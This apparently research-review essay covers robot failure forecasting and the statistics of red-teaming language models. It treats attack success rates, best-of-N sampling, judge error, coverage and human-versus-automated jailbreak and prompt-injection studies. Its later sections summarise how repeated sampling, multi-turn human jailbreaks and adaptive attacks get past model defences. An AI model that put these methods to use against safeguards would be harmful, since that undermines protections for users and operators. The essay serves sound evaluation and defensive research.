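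Research on monitors that watch a robot while it works faces the same problem. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) stresses the difference between an unfamiliar situation that a policy can handle and an actual failure, and *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses separate predictors for the two. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) warns that a conformal guarantee doesn't necessarily hold when conditions change. It recommends testing a monitor on changes that weren't used to build it, since the monitor may have learned to recognise only the changes that were.

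### More than 500 trials

The team tested two policies. A hybrid policy used a conventional planner for long movements and learned control close to an object, while a plain diffusion policy used learned control throughout. A diffusion model refines random noise step by step, in this case into a movement. Each policy succeeded in about 65% of 30 nominal trials. The team then ran each policy at least 20 times under each of the twelve factors and compared the results with forecasts from 100 edited views per factor.

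| Forecast from | Measure | Hybrid policy | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited views | Rank correlation | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Edited views | Mean error in success rate | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Real views | Rank correlation | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real views | Mean error in success rate | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that RoboART put the factors in exactly the right order of difficulty. RoboART correctly predicted that added objects and people would affect the hybrid policy little, lighting and mat colour more, and table height most. It also correctly predicted that the plain policy would be more vulnerable than the hybrid policy to blue light and a changed table height.

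Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues describe the errors as roughly within the noise of a 20-trial estimate, which seems right for the hybrid policy. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/20}\approx0.11$, and even a perfect forecast would seem off by about 0.09 on average. The hybrid policy's average error of 0.10 is close to that, but an average error of 0.19 is too large to be noise alone.

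The forecasts also depend on how many nominal views the detector uses and how many neighbours it averages over. Across the combinations the team tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy. For the plain policy it ranged from 0.52 to 0.75, apart from one combination that gave 0.17. The main results use combinations near the top of these ranges. Someone using RoboART as intended, with no hardware results to compare against, would have to choose a combination without knowing these correlations.

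For the lower half of the table, the team tested the detector on about 20 real photographs per factor, taken at the start of the hardware trials, instead of the edited views. The average errors were slightly larger than with the edited views for the plain policy and twice as large for the hybrid one. Real photographs should have improved the forecasts if unrealistic editing were the main source of error. But 20 photographs give a noisier anomaly rate than 100, so this comparison doesn't show how much the editing matters.

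For the plain policy, the usual procedure flagged most of the photographs in this test, so the team had to loosen the threshold. They recalculated it as if nominal success were 0.8 instead of 0.65, which moved it from the 47th to the 57th smallest score among their 70 held-out views. They suspected that 70 views were too few for such a large representation, and they may well be right. But nobody can tell that a threshold flags too many views without knowing how the robot actually did, so the 0.8 correlation for real views is weaker evidence of forecasting ability than the figures for edited views.

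### Retraining on the worst conditions

This forecast can help engineers decide which new demonstrations to collect. The team took the three conditions with the lowest predicted success for the hybrid policy (blue light, a blue mat and a changed table height) and spent about an hour collecting roughly 100 demonstrations in each. They then continued training the policy on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new.

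Success in those three conditions rose to between two and seven times its earlier level. It also rose two- to fivefold under the red and green lights and mats, for which the team had collected no new data, and improved somewhat in nominal conditions. But red light is similar to blue light, so this is a fairly easy test of whether retraining generalises, which a later section discusses. The experiment also did not compare the retrained policy with one given the same number of demonstrations from conditions chosen another way. It therefore shows that demonstrations from difficult conditions helped, but not that RoboART's choice of conditions was better than a roboticist's or an even split across all twelve factors.

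Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) did make comparisons of this kind in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, a follow-up study co-authored by Anirudha Majumdar. They tried to estimate how much the robot would gain from more data on each factor. They removed the demonstrations that varied a factor, added them back in stages, trained a policy at each stage and fitted a curve to the results. They then used their budget for new demonstrations on the factors whose extended curves rose most steeply.

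With 100 new demonstrations, this method reached an average success rate of 66.9% across five simulated tasks, compared with 55.4% when the demonstrations were split equally and 58.5% when they all went to the factor with the lowest success rate. The gap was much wider in one version of a peg-insertion task, where the method reached 45.3% and the lowest-success rule reached 28.1%. More data therefore does not always help most in the condition where a robot does worst. RoboART's retraining experiment used a version of the lowest-success rule, so its gains might have been larger with a different choice.

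Zha and colleagues also tried replacing success rates with a similarity score like RoboART's, computed from real opening views of the new conditions. This version beat the simpler rules in five of six simulated comparisons, twice by less than one percentage point. In the sixth, it reached 73.4% and an equal split reached 78.5%, although the paper reports that it beat the simpler rules consistently. The similarity score still looks useful for choosing data because it saves so many trials.

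### What RoboART cannot see

RoboART's edits are only partly realistic. When it changed the colour of the light, it left the shadows as they were. It edited the images from the overhead and wrist cameras separately, so the same new bin could have a different shape in each. To imitate a different table height, it recoloured the mat and then enlarged the table in the picture. The resulting forecast of a severe failure was correct, but it may have been partly due to the mat's new colour.

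The detector examines only the opening view of each episode, so it can miss later failures, such as when a robot recognises the scene but loses its grip halfway to the box. RoboART also can't detect a change that doesn't alter the image, such as a heavier object. Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues suggest physical simulation for such cases, although building a simulator accurate enough for a policy that relies on camera images can take months.

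There was no human red team either, so we don't know whether RoboART would have beaten a group of roboticists at ranking the twelve factors, though the table-height result suggests that intuition can mislead. People also did an important part of the work by choosing factors that commonly cause trouble for policies of this type. RoboART then estimated how much each one mattered. The team proposes a later version that would automate some of the choosing too, by looking for new factors similar to the worst ones already found.

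### Letting the robot act inside a video

Later systems deal with the first-frame problem by simulating the whole episode with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the cameras will show after the robot moves. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, adapted the video generator Veo 2 for this purpose. Anirudha Majumdar was also among the authors of this work. A test in changed surroundings goes like this:

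1. An image model edits the view from the overhead camera, and the team changes the robot's instruction to match if necessary.
2. A version of Veo generates matching views for the other three cameras.
3. The policy receives these views and chooses its next movements.
4. Veo generates what the cameras would then show, and the policy responds to the new images. This continues for eight seconds.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

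The team compared the forecasts with more than 1,600 real trials, using eight versions of a policy on five tasks. They tested five of these versions in changed surroundings, with a coloured cloth on the table, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects as closely as they could.

For the policy that did best in nominal conditions, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but this is a rough figure because only four kinds of change were tested. The simulator consistently underestimated success rates. The system therefore looks better suited to ranking conditions than to deciding whether a robot is reliable enough to use.

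A video can also show how a policy fails, which an anomaly rate can't. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana instead. The team found that in many of the failures with unfamiliar objects, the policy moved towards something it had been trained on. An engineer who saw only a low success rate might have thought the robot had trouble gripping the brush.

The team also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour that would be dangerous to provoke in a laboratory. They generated scenes containing a hazard and an ambiguous request, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro filter out those in which the danger was obvious without running the policy. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and closed a laptop on a pair of scissors when told to close it. Both behaviours also occurred when the team recreated the scenes with real props. The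 examples are persuasive, but the team did not report how many predicted hazards failed to appear on the real robot, or how many real ones the simulator missed.

Veo still had trouble with small objects and physical contact, and in one video a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else.

### Simulators that expect success

More recently, *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven other world models could predict when a small change to a scene would make a policy much less reliable. It used a conventional physics simulator as the reference and selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions in which the policy's success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points.

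In one pair, a policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0% when a bottle was turned from −60° to −80°. Four world models predicted that the success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across all the models and pairs, 400 of 420 predictions (95.2%) understated the size of the change.

Choosing pairs with large drops leaves the models more room to understate the drop than to overstate it, so the 95.2% probably exaggerates the bias somewhat. But the models were also often wrong about which of the two conditions was worse. The best model for each type of change was right 68.5% of the time for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, compared with 95% to 100% when the team reran the physics simulator. Veo was not among the seven models, and in the earlier study it erred in the opposite direction, predicting too much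 failure.

One plausible cause is that world models have learned assumptions of their own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, point out that training data usually show only one course of action from each starting point. A model can fit such data without learning what would happen if the robot did something else. They altered the movements in successful demonstrations (for instance by releasing an object too early) and ran the altered versions to see which ones failed. On one set of tasks, a model with only standard training predicted success for about 80% of 484 sequences that had failed.

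Further training on these altered demonstrations, both failures and successes, reduced that figure to 30%, or 38% on average over four training runs. The share of successful sequences that the model wrongly marked as failures rose from 31% to 38%, so part of the improvement came from predicting failure more often overall. On a different set of tasks, the model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes. The share of failures that a tester recognises is therefore informative only alongside its rate of false alarms.

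Some results are much more favourable. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) describes a world model whose predicted success rates for six policies correlated at 0.983 with the real rates over 540 evaluations. This model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policies never had to respond to its mistakes. It also only had to rank whole policies, which is easier than finding the angle at which a bottle becomes impossible to grasp. In *WorldFailBench*, the model that best tracked differences in overall success between policies was almost useless for predicting the stage of a task at which each policy would fail.

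### Searching for the bad outcome

If a simulator rarely shows failures by default, a red team can search for them. The same movement can have several outcomes (a bag of coffee beans dropped from a height may or may not spill), and a world model built on diffusion generates a different video for each sample of random noise. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for noise that produces a specified bad outcome, and then prefer actions for which even this search finds nothing bad:

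$$a^*=\arg\min_a\ \max_{\epsilon}\ C\big(f(\epsilon,o,a)\big).$$

Here $f$ generates a video from noise $\epsilon$, the robot's current view $o$ and a sequence of actions $a$, and $C$ is high when the bad outcome occurs. The inner part searches for the worst case, like the earlier search over backgrounds, but it varies what happens after the robot acts.

A person writes a description such as "the coffee beans spill", and a vision-language model scores how well each video matches it. The search also penalizes statistically unusual noise, because such noise produces impossible videos. In the examples shown, the search produced a spill from an open bag of coffee beans, but not from a closed bag or a bag of sticky sweets.

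The method found a failure in 94% of 100 real sequences that had ended in failure, compared with 54% for random sampling with the same computing budget. Because all 100 were failures, this test couldn't measure false alarms on the robot tasks, but a simpler experiment with a simulated car found few. Seo and colleagues then retrained a policy, giving less weight to successful demonstrations that could plausibly have gone wrong. Its success rate on real tasks was 71%, compared with 39% when every demonstration had equal weight.

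The search can only find outcomes that the world model has learned to generate. A driving model whose additional training included no collisions could not generate them even when the search targeted them. Retraining a policy can also lead it into situations where nobody has checked the simulator, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends validating simulators again after the policy changes.

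Similar methods now generate tests for systems that only classify or describe pictures. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, start with a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly" and have a language model add another object, a descriptive detail or a new setting. A filter removes captions that read unnaturally, an image generator draws the rest, and an object detector checks that the dragonfly is still visible. The program keeps the picture that is hardest for a relatively weak classifier, then changes its caption again. After three rounds, the picture might show a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup in front of a blurred pond, surrounded by tiny planets.

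Accuracy fell by about 45% on image classification and about 23% on questions about pictures, including for models that were not used to choose the images. The language model proposed the specific changes, which goes further than RoboART, but people had chosen the three kinds of change based on weaknesses found in earlier research.

The object detector limits the search as well. If an unusual background keeps both the detector and the classifier from recognizing the dragonfly, the program discards the picture, so the test set misses failures that the two models share. The remaining pictures are difficult, but many are also unlikely to occur. Poor accuracy on dragonflies among planets is weak evidence about how a model will do with dragonflies in a garden at dusk.

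## How success is judged and counted

The drop in accuracy on pictures like the dragonfly among planets depends on which pictures the program keeps. Attack success rates similarly depend on what the testers tried, how often they tried it and who decided whether it had worked.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They start with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one survive for three years. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate survival among future patients. It would be invalid to compare two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other. Chouldechova and colleagues think red-teaming studies often make similarly mismatched comparisons.

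### What the number estimates

Their threat model has three parts. The success criteria $s$ define which replies count as failures of the target. The distribution of goals $\mathcal{D}$ describes what attackers want, such as the harmful requests they would make. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover the attacker's access, information and resources. With one attempt per goal, the quantity of interest is

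$$\alpha=\Pr_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[s(R,P)=1\big],$$

where $P$ is a request and $R$ is the target's reply to an attack made under $\mathcal{C}$. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ directly. A study has a finite list of requests instead of $\mathcal{D}$ and a fallible judge instead of $s$, and its attack success rate is an estimate of $\alpha$.

Comparing two such rates is sound if the comparison has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying quantities are worth comparing, which two-year and three-year survival are not. Measurement validity means that each rate measures its own quantity well.

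An attack's measured success rate can be invalid if some of the test requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a company's rules would forbid. Of the ten requests about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 80% in this category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but some of those successes were probably models answering acceptable questions.

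### One attempt or several hundred

Huang and colleagues tested their own attack, which varies the settings that control randomness in a model's replies. They reported a success rate of 89% against a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for GCG, the search for character strings mentioned earlier. These rates estimate different quantities, because their attack drew 392 replies to each request (eight at each of 49 settings) and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while GCG got a single reply per request.

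If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p=0.005$, the chance of at least one success is 0.5% for one attempt, 39% for 100 and 98% for 800. An attack that rarely works in a single trial may be almost certain to work for someone who can automate hundreds of attempts.

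Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment with 49 replies at every setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the replies are). The chance that at least one of the 49 succeeded generally rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed, but raised others from practically no chance to a slight one, which is often enough for at least one of 49 tries to succeed.

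They also tested the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues without a jailbreak. When they drew 50 replies to each request at a high temperature, 83% of the requests got at least one reply that their judge counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the original comparison scored 88% against the same model with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little. Still, researchers who propose a sophisticated attack should probably first show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

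The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. Suppose the average chance is again 0.5%, but 10% of requests have a 5% chance each and the rest have none. After 100 attempts per request, the attacker has succeeded on 9.9% of requests instead of 39%, and even 800 attempts per request can't raise the figure above 10%. For a given average, unequal chances always make success grow more slowly.

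Published results show this pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, the rates would have been 38% for ten and 99% for 100. Opus 4.5 is no longer current, and Anthropic has since called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on a prompt-injection benchmark, but there is no reason to think newer models are equally vulnerable to every request.

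Real attempts aren't independent either. An attacker who learns from each refusal may have a better chance on the tenth attempt than on the first. One who keeps rewording a bad idea may fail 100 times for the same reason.

Because of these differences, the attack that does better at one attempt may do worse at 1,000. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on GPT-4.1-mini using 159 harmful requests. An attack that randomly altered letters at first succeeded less often than a trained model that wrote suffixes, but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random attack had succeeded on 93% of the requests and the trained model on 75%.

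Feng and colleagues also tried to predict the results of 1,000 attempts from the first 100. The obvious method, estimating $p$ separately for each request and applying the formula, had an average error of 12 percentage points. It never overestimated success, because it assigns a chance of zero to any request for which the first 100 attempts all failed. Their own method assumes that the chances follow a smooth curve (a Beta distribution), which allows a small chance of success even for those requests. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points.

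Under that assumption, the share of requests with no success after $N$ attempts falls roughly as a power of $N$ when $N$ is large. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how this can happen even though the chance of repeated failure on any single problem falls exponentially. The easy problems are solved early, so the average increasingly reflects the hard ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that attack success follows a clean power law, which is a reason to distrust forecasts far beyond the number of attempts tested.

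### Attempts, people and groups

A red-teaming contest can have several correct success rates, depending on what is counted. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions, but participants broke all 13 models. As at DEF CON in 2023, participants chose what to submit, so the 12.8% also depends on their judgement.

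*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. Participants still got every model to show every type of forbidden behaviour they targeted.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose three people and three runs of an AI attacker test the hospital's message-sorting assistant. Each person and each run makes five attempts at each of four scenarios, trying to get an urgent message marked as routine. The table below gives invented numbers of successes out of five.

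| Tester | Misspelt symptom | Symptom after a parking question | Relative writes for the patient | Translated idiom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Engineer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpreter | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI, run 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AI, run 2 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AI, run 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The same data give four comparisons:

| Unit | What it counts | People | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
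| Attempt | Successful attempts | 7 of 60 (12%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Scenario, for one tester | Pairs of tester and scenario with a success | 4 of 12 (33%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| Person or run | Testers with any success | 2 of 3 (67%) | 3 of 3 (100%) |
| Whole group | Scenarios that anyone broke | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The people do worse than the AI on the first three measures and better on the last. If the hospital could use only one tester and had no way to tell who was skilled, the second row would be the most relevant. If it wanted a list of weaknesses to repair, the last row would matter more. The AI could as easily have done better as a group, for instance if its runs had tried different things and the people had all worked in the same way.

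One interpreter accounts for most of the human group's advantage. Dziemian and colleagues also note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. A group's total therefore depends heavily on who joins. Because the total can only rise as the group grows, a fair comparison needs groups of similar size or cost.

Human and AI red teamers also need to be judged by the same definition of success. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), a human attack counted only if the agent carried out the injected task and also finished the user's task, whereas an automated attack only had to make the agent carry out the injected task.

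### When the judge is wrong

Let $t$ be the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of unsuccessful attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

$$m=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to construct two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%. A judge that is 80% accurate on each system gives a rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other, for instance when $t=0.76$ and $f=0.16$ for the first system and $t=0.90$ and $f=0.30$ for the second. Checking that a judge is equally accurate on both systems is therefore not enough to ensure that their measured success rates are comparable.

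The problem also occurs in practice. In one cited example, an attack had a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku appeared more vulnerable instead of Sonnet.

A comparison of people and AI is especially exposed to this, because the two may draw out different kinds of reply. People might coax a model into subtly harmful advice that a judge misses. An automated attack full of strange characters might produce garbled replies that a judge mistakes for harm. Here are invented figures for such a case:

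| | People's attacks | AI's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate, $\alpha$ | 30% | 20% |
| Real successes recognised, $t$ | 70% | 90% |
| False alarms, $f$ | 5% | 25% |
| Measured success rate, $m$ | 24.5% | 38% |

The AI seems to win although the people did better. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends checking a sample of the judge's decisions against human labels and then solving for the true rate:

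$$\alpha=\frac{m-f}{t-f}.$$

With the right $t$ and $f$ for each column, this correction recovers 30% and 20%. With one pair of averages for both columns ($t=0.80$, $f=0.15$), it gives about 15% for the people and 35% for the AI, which is worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration this way assumes the judge behaves the same everywhere. The correction is also unstable when the judge is weak. If $t=0.55$ and $f=0.45$, a one-percentage-point error in $m$ becomes a ten-point error in $\alpha$.

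Automatic judges can be inaccurate. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful and, by the paper's counts, confirmed only 1,437 as harmful. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these replies, did only slightly better than chance on average. One judge's accuracy on replies to plain harmful requests was 45% when a Llama model wrote the replies and 58% when a Gemma model did. Agreement between judges didn't help much, since they were sometimes nearly unanimous and wrong.

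These figures probably make judges look worse than they usually are. One judge had already rated every reply in the sample harmful, so replies that fool judges are overrepresented. When people checked 500 replies for *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that process audio, they disagreed with the judge about only 46. Of these, 43 were false alarms in which the model had clearly refused and then explained the danger or suggested something safer.

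A judge's false alarms inflate the measured success rate more as the number of attempts grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attacker who gets 100 harmless replies to each request will seem to succeed on about 63% of requests. This may explain why, in one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request. The correction ignores real successes that the judge missed, so it can only lower a success rate.

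When a judge misses successful attacks, the target can look safer than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of replies could make a judge miss up to 24 percentage points more of the harmful ones. A judge relies on learned patterns of what harm looks like, so an attack can cause a distribution shift for the judge as well as for the target.

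### Counting different failures

A success rate doesn't measure coverage, even if every attempt is judged correctly. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an automated search still found 44 failures after researchers removed its requirement to cover different categories, but all 44 were in two of the six categories.

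A simple coverage measure is the share of categories with at least one success. In the hospital example, the people covered 100% of the categories and the AI covered 50%. *AutoPI* (2026) applies the same idea to prompt injection techniques. Coverage tends to grow with the number of successes, so an attacker with 200 successes will usually cover more categories than an equally varied one with ten. The researchers therefore compare an equal number of successes from each attacker.

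The list of categories is a harder problem. *AutoPI*'s attacker builds its injections from the same list of techniques that the researchers use to score it, which they acknowledge could inflate its coverage. Failures outside the listed categories also go uncounted, as they do in Samvelyan and colleagues' archive.

Other measures compare the attacks with one another, so they need no list of categories. Some count shared sequences of words, while others measure distances between representations of meaning, as Beutel and colleagues did. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that attacks far apart in meaning by such a measure may still involve the same risk or style of attack. *RedTopic* (2025) notes that a method designed to vary words and sentences still produced a narrow range of topics.

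*AutoPI* partly avoids these problems by comparing the techniques used in successful attacks. If one attack uses role play and urgency while another uses urgency and translation, they share one technique out of three, so their distance is $1-\tfrac13=\tfrac23$. The average distance over all pairs shows whether an attacker relies on the same few techniques. But different techniques may exploit the same learned assumption, and none of these measures counts assumptions directly.

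### No failures in 300 trials

A reproducible failure is informative without any rate, but what a red team learns from finding none depends on how it chose the tests.

Suppose the hospital draws 300 messages at random from last month's records and the assistant sorts all of them correctly. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be $0.99^{300}\approx0.049$. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the hospital can put an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate with 95% confidence. The 95% bound after $n$ clean trials is about $3/n$, so bounding the rate at one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 messages, all sorted correctly.

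*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for drug trials that record no side effects, and advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If the hospital's judge detects only 70% of failures, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.4%. The lower bound remains zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the clean result doesn't show that any risk exists.

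The calculation also requires the 300 trials to be independent. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that many benchmarks contain variations on a few templates. If the 300 messages came from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and results within a template had a correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 88 independent messages. The bound would then be roughly 3.4%. When an expert revises each attack after seeing the last reply, the whole session counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

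The bound applies only to the distribution the trials came from. Running 300 trials from $P_0$ without a failure puts no limit on the failure rate under a different distribution, $P_1$. Red-team tests are not random samples of use, since testers look for unusual and difficult inputs. A 20% attack success rate therefore doesn't mean that the assistant mishandles 20% of real messages, and 300 failed attacks don't mean that it mishandles fewer than 1%.

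Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is good evidence that the collections don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur had no data to check this.

A failed attack can be good evidence of safety if the same attack usually works on unsafe models and rarely on safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the target is unsafe fall by a factor of nine ($0.9/0.1$). If the campaign instead breaks 85% of safe models, failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5 ($0.15/0.10$). The attack success rate against unsafe models is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine how strongly a failed attack supports safety. To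 estimate the success rates on both safe and unsafe models, testers would have to try their methods on models already known to be one or the other, and few developers report such tests.

Small failure rates matter in large-scale use, since a rate just under 1% would still allow nearly 10,000 errors in a million messages. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful output, even when that chance was tiny, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

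That is a useful gain from a small test, but Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. If the hospital opened its new clinic and relatives began writing most of the messages, neither this forecast nor the 1% bound would still apply.

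## What direct comparisons of people and AI have found

In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI found that people broke defended language models far more often than automated attacks did. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported the reverse, using automated attackers they had built. The targets, tasks, budgets and what was counted also changed between these studies, so the results don't form a simple trend.

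### Many turns against one

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes Scale AI's study of models that other researchers had fitted with defences against jailbreaks. Automated attacks had reportedly succeeded against these defences on fewer than 10% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Scale AI's human testers succeeded on more than 70%.

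In Scale AI's comparison, the people could hold a conversation, while each automated attack had to work in a single message. The team released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, or about five each. The study therefore changed both the attacker and the number of turns. Separating their effects would require testing both people and AI with one turn and with many, and the study covers only two of those four combinations.

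A single-turn attack can take many tries to find. GCG, the automated search for character strings, sends the target 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to produce one short string. The people's advantage therefore can't have come from making more attempts.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, from October 2025, gives some evidence on a third combination, AI with one turn, using automated attacks that revised a single prompt in response to scores. It reports success rates of 96% and 98% on HarmBench against RPO, a defence that adds a protective prompt. The attacks also broke circuit breakers, one of the defences that Scale AI had tested. This suggests that much of the original gap arose because the earlier automated attacks were generic, while people could see how a defence behaved and adjust to it. The extra turns probably helped people adjust, but nobody has measured how Scale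 AI's testers would have done with one message.

### Crucible's volunteers

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 400 days of attacks on Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. Users tried, for example, to make protected language models reveal secrets or misuse connected tools. Between February 2024 and March 2025, 1,674 users sent 214,271 queries to 30 challenges, and 1.97% of the queries succeeded.

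The main comparison counts each user's work on a challenge once, however many queries the user sent. This is sensible because one user sent 37,698 of the queries. Users solved 47.6% of the challenges they attempted only by hand and 69.5% of those where they used any automation. The second figure combines 160 user-challenge pairs that were purely automated, of which 76.9% succeeded, and 187 that mixed automated and manual work, of which 63.1% succeeded.

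Crucible didn't record whether sessions were manual or automated, so Mulla and colleagues inferred this from the logs. They first classified sessions as automated if they had more than 1,000 queries or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if they had ten or fewer queries in total. They then used a classifier and two language models to help sort the less obvious cases. The number of queries was the classifier's most important feature.

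These rules mix up method and effort. Someone who typed three messages and lost interest counts as a manual failure, while someone who sent thousands counts as automated partly because they persisted. If every query had the average 1.97% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 30% after 18 queries and 98% after 200. The actual chance per query ranged from 28% on the easiest challenge to 0.03% on the hardest, but persistence alone could still produce a large gap between the manual and automated groups.

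Differences in skill are another likely explanation. Users chose their own methods, and only about 5% of the pairs involved automation. A user who can write a program to attack a language model probably knows more about such models than the average user. Randomly assigning users to work by hand or with a program would have made the two groups similar in skill.

On the other hand, the 63.1% could understate how much automation helped users in the mixed pairs. A user who solved a challenge by hand had no reason to write a program for it, so these pairs probably include many challenges on which manual work had already failed. Mulla and colleagues also compared success rates within each challenge and found that automation had the higher rate on most of them, so the overall gap isn't just a result of people automating the easy ones. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, people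 who succeeded manually were often about five times faster than automation.

The study also probably does not compare people with AI. A program that sends a list of prompts written by its user is a simple tool, and the user still devises the tests. Crucible supplied sample code for this purpose. The study is better evidence that people should use programs than that AI systems can replace people.

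### Five hundred people and one search

*The Attacker Moves Second* mostly covers automated attacks, but the study also included an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked defended AI agents with prompt injections. An appendix compares people with an automated search on 29 scenarios. As a group, the people succeeded in all 29. The search succeeded in 20 (69%), the best individual in 75%, and a fixed set of older attacks in none.

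The group's result pools every participant's attempts. If each of 50 people had an independent one-in-ten chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would break it 99.5% of the time ($1-0.9^{50}$). A group can therefore score perfectly even if each person usually fails. The search didn't have hundreds of differently trained versions whose successes could be pooled.

Comparing the search with one person avoids pooling contestants' results, but the researchers picked the best individual after seeing everyone's results. A fair comparison would match that person with the best of many different searches, or a typical contestant with a typical search. The six-point difference is also only about two scenarios out of 29, which is too small to rank the person and the search.

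However, the people's attacks counted only if the agent also finished its user's task, and some of the search's successes might have failed this test. The result is fairly good evidence that a large crowd could break scenarios that this search couldn't, but it is little evidence about whether one skilled person was better than the search.

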